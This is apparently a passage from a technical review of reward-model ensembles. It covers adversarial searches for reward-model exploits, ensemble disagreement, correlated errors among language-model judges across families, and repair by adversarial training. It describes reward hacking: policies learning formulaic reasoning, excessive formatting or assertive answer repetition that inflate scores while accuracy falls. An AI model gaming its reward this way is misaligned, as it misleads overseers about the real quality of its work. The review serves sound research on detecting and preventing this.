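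The ensemble members in that experiment were two copies of a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same comparisons in different orders. An attack counted only if a 70-billion-parameter gold model scored the response in roughly the worst 5%. Changing the data order was therefore enough to give the two copies many exploitable errors that they didn't share.

Disagreement nevertheless barely correlated with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), compared with −0.70 on the responses from the search. The stronger correlation partly reflects the search itself, which looked for responses that the second model scored low. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is more useful for finding bad examples than as a penalty throughout training.

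The attacks also worked on three large public reward models when a different reward model served as the second one. Human judges agreed that the attack response was worse than an ordinary one in 79 to 100% of cases. One target gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. AI judges were less reliable. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on a reward model built on Llama 3.1, while a larger Llama model confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that AI judges may be vulnerable to the same attacks.

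To repair a reward model, they add about 1,000 of these responses to its training data, each paired with an ordinary response that is marked as better. This needs no new human labels. After two rounds, the same search no longer found successful attacks. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. In the simulated setting, their best gold score was only slightly higher than before, so the main benefit was stability. The repaired model did as well as or better than ensembles that used the mean or subtracted the standard deviation. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to each other.

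Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can only find errors that the second model doesn't share. If the search finds nothing after two rounds, that doesn't show that the reward model is sound. They also found that a policy trained too long against the original reward model often wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. This resembles the seed experiments, where most ensemble members rewarded the overuse of lists. If the second model also rewards heavy formatting, a large λ steers the search away from it.

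### Cost and evidence

The table lists the resources each method needs beyond those of an ordinary ensemble, except for adversarial training, which Bukharin and colleagues compared with standard training on one reward model.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | None, but each member sees fewer distinct comparisons | Reward models | Slightly better link between disagreement and error, not significant |
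| Separate data for each member | None, but each member has much less data | Preference models (Formenti and colleagues) | Moderate warning signal, with no matched ensemble on shared data |
| Penalty on similar adapters | Time to compute singular values | Reward models | Little change in accuracy or calibration; disagreement rose more gradually |
| Penalty on similar outputs | Small | Mainly image classifiers | Helped small networks, harmed most large ones |
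| DivDis | About twice the computation per training step, plus a few labels | Image and text classifiers | Large gains where the training data had a perfect shortcut |
| D-BAT | Members train one after another | Image classifiers | Large gains with a perfect shortcut; better warnings on unfamiliar images |
| Adversarial training | About three times the computation (672 GPU hours against 224) | Reward models | Two to three times as many training steps before quality fell |

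Adversarial training has the best results on reward models, but it gets them by correcting errors on which two models already disagree. Of the methods covered here, only DivDis and D-BAT try to expose errors that all members share, by making the members disagree about them. An experiment using simulated preferences with a known bonus for lists could test whether this works on reward models, by checking whether the members disagree about lists that a policy has learned to overuse.

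## Error comparisons across model families

In the seed experiments, ensemble members exposed more of each other's overrating when they were pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining. Members from different model families differ in more than their pretraining seed, so they might expose even more. Most of the evidence comes from language models prompted to answer questions or judge answers. Much less comes from trained reward models, and the two kinds of evidence don't fully agree.

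### Nine prompted judges from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

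The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula in the theory section, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, up from 1.96 for five judges, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation of judges with independent errors predicted about 94%.

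All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so they all chose the same wrong label on 29. On the remaining 22 of those 51 items, they split between the two wrong labels, so their disagreement was still a warning sign.

Disagreement was therefore useful here, since at least one judge dissented on about 250 of the 280 items that the majority vote got wrong. But at least one judge dissented on 68% of all items, so a reviewer would have had to check most of the dataset to find those errors.

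The effective number of judges was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 1.99 on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the task closest to a reward model's work. On RewardBench, the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94.

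Model family explained little of the correlation between judges' errors. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. However, two same-family pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was about twice as large on RewardBench.

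### Separating shared errors from hard questions

Judges can have correlated errors without sharing any habits, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they have a correlation of 0.19 over the whole set.

Kohli used the human labels to control for item difficulty, counting an item as harder the more evenly people had split on it. He sorted the items into three groups by difficulty and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This preserved each judge's error rate in each group but broke any link between judges on particular items. After shuffling, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the real value of 0.39.

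Three groups are a coarse measure of difficulty. Using ten instead raised the share of the majority vote's shortfall that difficulty explained from 6.8% to 13.5%. Across the datasets, at least 66% of the shortfall remained unexplained. Human disagreement also measures difficulty for people, so an item that is clear to people but confuses every language model counts as easy. This classification is right for a developer, because an ensemble fails to flag errors that all its models make and people don't.

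Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. These items are a useful check because the majority label is a questionable standard where people were nearly evenly split, since judges who side with a large minority all count as wrong.

Human annotators appear to do much better in a simulation, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for a panel of ten. The simulation draws ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of all the annotators. Each simulated annotator's labels therefore come from different people on different items, so it can't have consistent habits, and the method makes the simulated annotators partly independent. On the main dataset, the effective number implies a correlation of about 0.08, close to the 0.06 that the judges had after shuffling. The result shows how well independent annotators would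 do, and real annotators may share more errors.

### Errors grow more alike as models improve

Larger studies of models answering multiple-choice questions find the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford benchmark collection, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which has more answer options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

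They then estimated how this rate depends on what the two models have in common.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face, 349 models | Helm, 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than company in how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy, so a developer choosing among open models has some reason to mix families. However, models from different companies can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

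Another part of the study is closer to reward modeling because the models gave numerical ratings. Twenty models rated how well resumes matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the resume-job pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the rating errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, any number of such models combined would be equivalent to no more than about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much error the models share, because any mistake in the human ratings counts as an error by every model, as with the single noisy anchor in the theory section.

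Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 70% accurate on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, their similarity is 0.5.

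The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain some of it, because accurate models that all give the true answer would be counted as making the same error.

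Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Qwen2.5-72B judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues found that the bias also extended beyond families. After they controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A reward model could therefore overrate a policy from a different family if the two make similar mistakes.

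### Questions that defeat every model

Pairwise error correlations don't determine how often a whole group of models fails together. Suppose three models each fail half of all questions, and any two fail together on a quarter of them, as they would by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three could still fail together on a quarter of questions, if on each question either exactly one model fails or all three do. Or all three could never fail together, if on each question either none fail or exactly two do.

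The variance of the mean score's error depends only on the members' variances and pairwise correlations. But the minimum score is too high only when every member overrates the response, so a developer who uses the minimum needs to know how often all members overrate the same response.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models were solving problems rather than judging answers. The last column compares the measured rate with a prediction from the average pairwise correlation. The prediction assumes that a model's chance of failing depends on one shared factor and some individual variation, both following a bell curve.

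| Task | Questions that all models failed | Rate | Measured rate ÷ predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Harder competition math | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice, 52 models | 0 of 130 | 0% | none |

The prediction fails because there seem to be some questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose every model fails on 5% of questions, and each independently fails on 20% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%, and adding more models barely lowers that rate. Under the bell-curve assumption, the rate would keep falling towards zero. In line with this, the ratio on MATH-500 rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for all 67.

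The ratio of 8.3 is high partly because the models' errors were less correlated on the harder math problems, which lowered the prediction. With the correlation set to the MATH-500 value, the ratio falls to 3.3. All the ratios are imprecise because they are based on only 5 to 17 shared failures. Some of those failures may also be grading errors, since the best model scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, which is low for a leading model of 2026. An automatic grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format could mark every model wrong at once.

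The zero for multiple-choice science is partly a result of guessing. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be less than one in a million. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, all the models failed on 10. Tests that ask a reward model to pick the better of two responses leave even more room for lucky guesses, so they could also hide shared failures.

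Errors in these newer models were also only modestly more correlated within families than between them. In a pool of 15, the average error correlation on a general mix of questions was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

### Prompted judges as a training reward

Unlike these studies, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* optimized a policy against the models it compared. It used the policy itself and one model from each of three other families as evaluators. Each evaluator gave the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of the four probabilities. Accuracy on grade-school math problems eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as described among the seed experiments.

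Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities heavily penalizes a single very low score. If three evaluators give 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. Even so, the policy found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly, and the collapse was much like the one when the policy was its own only evaluator.

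With a single evaluator, the policy had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes. All four evaluators in the ensemble received the same yes-or-no question, so they could easily share this bias. Trained reward models never answer that question, so the result may not carry over to ensembles of them.

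Showing the evaluator the true answers to some problems helped more than adding three model families, even though the policy was its own evaluator in those experiments. Providing answers for 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and 1% was enough to prevent most of the decline.

### Trained reward models under search

Afrin and Shihab provide the most direct evidence on trained reward models from different families. Their four-member ensemble had two models built on DeBERTa (a Microsoft language model designed to classify text), one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Two small language models each generated up to 32 candidate responses per prompt, and a separate reward model from the Llama family was used as a proxy for true quality.

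The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to 1.1 to 1.2. These values imply an average error correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within the pairs and 0.5 to 0.6 in the mixed ensemble, which suggests that mixing families helped. But the researchers tested no pair from different families and draw no conclusion about mixing. The models also differ in size, so the lower correlation may not be due to mixing families.

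The Llama-based stand-in is another single noisy anchor, so the value of 1.5 may be too low. For one generator, the measured error variance was 1.70 for the average member and 1.09 for the ensemble mean. If 0.5 of each came from noise in the stand-in, the effective number would be 2.0 instead of 1.56. The value of 1.5 could also be too high if the stand-in shares errors with the ensemble.

A second experiment avoids this issue by using math problems with known answers. Afrin and Shihab tested every ensemble that could be formed from five reward models on 32 candidate answers per problem, and averaged the results over ensembles of the same size so that no single model could determine the outcome. On 120 test problems, selecting answers by the mean score of all five models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model (95% confidence interval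 0.3 to 5.8). The five-member ensemble also overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less than single models did.

The table gives the counts behind the finding, mentioned earlier, that no other combining rule reliably beat the mean:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
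| Mean with disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariances | 13 |

Differences of one to three problems make it unlikely that any rule has a large advantage, though they don't show that the rules are equally good. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for 44 of the 120 problems, so every rule missed most of the available improvement.

The experiment covers only one task and a weak generator, a model with 360 million parameters whose answers were correct about 3% of the time. A stronger generator would produce more convincing wrong answers, and training one against the ensemble would be a much more intensive search for the ensemble's errors than drawing 32 random answers. It is also impossible to tell from math answers whether the ensemble's members share a bias toward confident or long answers that is unrelated to correctness.

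On open-ended prompts, reward models from different families may disagree too much to be useful. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, as possible stand-ins for true quality. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank responses in opposite orders. At least one must be a poor judge of those responses. If an ensemble contained both models, they would disagree about good and bad responses alike, so a developer could not use their disagreement to find reward hacks.

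### What a reward model keeps from its base model

The difference that Christian and colleagues found between their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also appears in reward models that developers already use. They had ten leading models score single words as answers to 54 variants of questions about the best or worst thing ever. For the best thing, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included an average of five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom.

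The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to such words, before any preference training. The researchers then compared instruction-tuned versions of different sizes. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model favored "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size. This need not conflict with the finding that better models make more similar errors. Those studies used benchmark questions with one right answer, on which accurate models must agree more, but models don't have to agree about what is best in life.

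These differences make disagreement harder to interpret. If a Llama-based member scores an answer about independence higher and a Gemma-based member scores one about family higher, neither is necessarily wrong. A disagreement penalty would lower the reward for both answers, and a reviewer would see many cases that are only matters of taste. Averaging is more useful here because it keeps one family's preferences from deciding the reward alone.

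This gap narrowed early in training, as described with the seed experiments, which is direct evidence that shared preference data can make model families more alike. The Gemma version's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for words such as "neighbors". The Llama version's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

The training method may also affect how much of the difference remains. There was still a large gap between another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training objective included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

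### Why different families share errors

Overlapping pretraining data is an obvious possible cause of these shared errors, since developers collect text from much the same web. It would explain why prompted models from different companies make similar mistakes even without a common preference dataset. However, none of these studies varied the pretraining data to test this.

Post-training probably contributes to this similarity too. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models. In the same analysis, Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, did not seem to add much diversity. A developer who varies only the architecture may therefore gain little diversity.

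Human labelers are another source of shared errors. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators have some of the same biases as AI judges, including a preference for long answers. The prefix-bias experiments described earlier show how labels can carry such a preference into reward models built on different base models. A shared source of labels could also explain why all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested rewarded unjustified confidence, though that study did not trace the cause.

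Errors from pretraining and errors from preference labels call for different remedies. Varying the base model can reduce errors from pretraining, but members trained on the same comparisons still learn the same labelers' habits. More of this shared preference data weakens the quirks of each base model while teaching all the members the same patterns in the labels. A developer could give each member a different preference dataset as well as a different base model, but this would help only if the labels came from separate sources, since two datasets labeled by the same AI judge would pass on the same mistakes.
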